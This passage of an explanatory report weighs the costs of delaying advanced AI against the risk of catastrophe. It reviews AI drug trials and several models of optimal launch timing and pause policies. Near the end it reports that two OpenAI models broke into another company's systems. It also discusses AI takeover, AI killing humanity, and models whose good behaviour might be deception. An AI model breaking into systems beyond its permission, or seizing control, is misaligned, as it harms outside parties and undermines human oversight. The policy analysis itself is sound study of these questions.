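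Other candidates have done worse. A Recursion drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels proved safe in a mid-stage trial in 2024 but showed little sign of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) reports that Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial. She adds that AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1, but this advantage may not last. That would fit Koller's diagnosis, since a well-designed molecule can be safe and still act on the wrong mechanism.

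None of this directly tests Piper's claim, which concerns AI able to do all the research that people do. Because trials take years, the 2026 results mostly reflect much older and weaker AI. They do show that a drug designed with AI still has to go through the same trials as any other.

### The contrast with mathematics

AI settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, when no AI drug had yet been approved. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can try an idea, find the mistake and try again at once. Shaywitz reports that Koller makes a similar point about programming, where a compiler quickly shows whether code is valid. The final test of a drug, however, may take years and cost millions.

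The success in mathematics supports Piper's third premise, because it shows that AI can do original research on problems human experts had failed to solve. It doesn't show that AI will cure diseases as quickly. But the slower progress in medicine doesn't mean that intelligence matters little there, because medical researchers also spend much of their time reasoning about what to test and what the results mean.

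How much AI could speed up medicine depends on how much of the time to a cure is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for results in animals and patients. If a tenth of it is unavoidable waiting, even instantaneous thinking would make research at most ten times as fast, which is Amodei's figure. If half of it is waiting, research could be at most twice as fast. For a cure that would otherwise arrive in 2200, a single ten-year wait at the end would be only 6% of the time from 2035, and the forum reader's optimism would be nearly right. But if each advance in understanding has to wait for its own experiments, waiting could take up a much larger share of the time, and AI could run trials in parallel only when they did not depend on each other's results.

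## Do the costs of delay outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

Even if cures would arrive as fast as Piper hopes, the case for hurrying depends on how dangerous hurrying is. The anonymous forum reader who wanted her to stress the danger borrowed an analogy from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry: would you board a plane if half its engineers thought there was a 10% chance of a crash that killed everyone?

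Another reader replied that whether people would board depends on where the plane is going. Almost nobody would take that risk to visit a random country, the reader said, but opinions would be more mixed about a flight to a world without scarcity, conflict or disease. A third reader agreed, but pointed out that the flight would offer only a chance of reaching such a world, because AI could also lead to something between death and utopia.

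An ethical problem also came up in the same exchange. With AI, everyone has to board the plane, so anyone who accepts the risk accepts it for everyone else. But refusing the risk also affects other people. The terminally ill people Cason spoke for will die if AI is delayed, and they can't choose to take the risk on their own. A lot therefore depends on how many people would die during a delay and how much safer developers could make AI in that time.

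### What a year of waiting has to achieve

To take this report's own example, suppose that AI ends all deaths on the day it arrives if it goes well, and kills everyone if it goes badly. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and at most 55 million of them, or 0.67%, would die during a year's delay. If the risk at launch is 10%, launching now saves 90% of people in expectation. Waiting a year saves more if it brings the risk below about 9.4%, a cut of just over 0.6 percentage points.

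A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. At the same death rate, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk from 10% to about 3.7%. After about sixteen years, even perfectly safe AI would not make up for the deaths during the delay.

These figures leave out the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Counting them strengthens the case for delay, as does allowing for cures that arrive gradually. But AI could also relieve poverty and illness, so a delay would do harm beyond the lives lost. A pause could also raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance through the hardware overhang Barnett describes.

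### Whether future people count

In his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the stars of our galactic supercluster could support about 10²³ people, so each second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years. This is an impersonal view, which also counts the good lives of people who may never exist.

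A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. Bostrom thought someone who holds this view should put much more emphasis on speed, because people now alive can benefit from advanced technology only if they live to see it. They would still have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

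Piper does not say which view she holds. The delays she describes would mostly hurt people alive today, including her grandparents, but the unrecoverable catastrophe she fears matters most if we also count future generations.

Delay is risky even on the impersonal view. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, notes that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation while it waits for an AI that might have protected it. He puts the risk of such catastrophes at roughly 0.1% a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile only while it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. That threshold is low, but much higher than the one Bostrom set in 2003.

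In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objects that *Astronomical Waste* does not apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. Barnett concludes that extinction by AI would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical loss.

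That follows only if the AI civilisation would be about as good as ours. Barnett thinks people are confused if they doubt that sophisticated AI systems could have moral value. But even conscious AI systems might fill the universe with things we would find worthless or horrible. One commenter replied to Barnett that our values still matter to us even though we will be dead.

### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out in detail what a person-affecting view implies. He was arguing against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was not responding to Piper. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

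He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, the launch still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure.

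The threshold is so high because the model assumes that AI defeats ageing. If AI added only 20 years, taking life expectancy from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The doubts about how fast medicine can advance therefore matter a great deal.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, which is not what Piper proposes. Bostrom's models of timing are closer to her question. In the simplest one, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. People live longest in expectation if developers launch as soon as the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). With his values of 2.5% for m₀ and 0.07% for m₁, the formula gives these delays:

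| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short delay is enough to get most of the reduction in risk. The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is very high.

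The formula is sensitive to the death rate, and Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's rate of 2.5% is much too high. It would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, nearly four times the actual number. It gives the right average lifespan only because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are unlikely to die soon. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.67% instead raises the best delay from eight months to about twelve years, or somewhat less because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

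Bostrom often finds it best to pause once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. Because he expects a burst of progress on safety followed by diminishing returns, the pause he favors often lasts some months or a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Piper also cared most about a pause just before AI made humans obsolete, but she wanted development to be slow before then as well.

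Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour shorter delays. This is a more general form of Cason's objection.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Many people care about what happens after they die, and Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000.

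Bostrom told online critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also thinks governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. In the paper, he grants that older people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that younger people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

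Bostrom's answer shows that the question is worth studying, but not that his results would hold under a mixed view, which gives weight to future generations as well as to people alive today. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that assumption alone lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model from eight months to about eleven years.

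Another reader found a problem with how the model treats people alive now. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The model would then favour killing 96.9% of people for certain so that the other 3.1% could live 1,400 years, because this raises the average remaining lifespan slightly above 40 years. Few people who care about everyone now alive would agree to that.

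Critics also asked why Bostrom gave so little weight to other ways of extending life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said such progress had been slow so far.

Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That standard would apply to a reckless launch, but its implications for a long delay are less clear, because a delay also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to it.

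### Why an economic model tolerates only 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one where AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year but everyone may die at the outset. In their main example, the planner accepts the AI takeover only if that risk is below 0.28%.

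The gap between 0.28% and 97% comes largely from which benefits of AI each model includes. In Bostrom's model, AI makes life 35 times as long, while in Growiec and Prettner's the only benefit is faster growth in consumption. Bostrom cites a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones in which the acceptable risk rises greatly when AI also reduces mortality.

Growiec and Prettner also assume that extra consumption soon adds very little to wellbeing. They set risk aversion at 1.5, which caps the wellbeing that consumption can provide. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the greatest wellbeing the formula allows, so AI can add almost nothing.

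If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 6%. If each doubling of consumption added the same amount of wellbeing, without a ceiling, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk.

Growiec and Prettner discount later wellbeing by 3% a year, so the planner's caution does not come from concern for the distant future. Under the same assumptions, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. Their 0.28%, like Bostrom's 97%, comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so neither figure is a direct test of Piper's proposal to build it later.

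### How much safety would a delay buy?

Barnett says he would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one point. He estimates that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths, although at 55 million a year the total would be 550 million. Both choices are consistent with the break-even example above. He favours acceleration because he thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would barely reduce the risk.

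Barnett argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to become safer in the same way, and saw no evidence that the good behaviour of models at the time was a deception. He wrote this in January 2026, six months before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems.

His history of technology is a good reason to release weak systems and learn from them. It is a worse guide to a system that could take over, because people can learn from a disaster, such as a plane crash, only when it leaves most of them unharmed. A commenter also pointed out that if society becomes safer by adapting to AI, speeding AI up leaves less time to adapt.

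Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion with similar arithmetic. He puts the yearly death rate at 0.75%, so a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or only people now alive. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, because the harms of waiting continue after the risk has become small.

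The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what a delay might achieve under specific rules. Four of them come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

- a pause in improving the most advanced models, while their chips serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research
- a requirement to use older models, for example nine months behind, for AI research
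- a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may run, for example 1% a month

Gan adds a pause in which the freed chips go to safety research, and a minimum share for safety research taken only from the customers' share.

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any step by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. One policy is to spend the first year only on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples during that year, repeating the original work takes an eighth of the chips instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research.

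This policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, which excludes the lives that earlier cures might have saved.

The inputs are the AI Futures Project's subjective estimates, and others put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10%. Delay could still be worthwhile at a lower starting risk. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the same proportional reduction would bring it down to about 0.5%, a much larger cut than is needed to justify a year's delay in the break-even example.

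The productivity of safety research matters more, and nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that a month of work at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. If true productivity is less than 57% of the assumed value, no policy can meet both the cap and the one-year limit. If it is close to zero, Barnett is right that waiting achieves little.

The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules. Bostrom warns that a real pause might push AI work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. Carlsmith worries that a worldwide agreement would concentrate power in whoever enforced it, and that improving algorithms would undermine limits on chips. At recent rates of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. But progress might slow during a pause, and Carlsmith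 thinks a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years. He expects those years to be the most valuable for alignment research.
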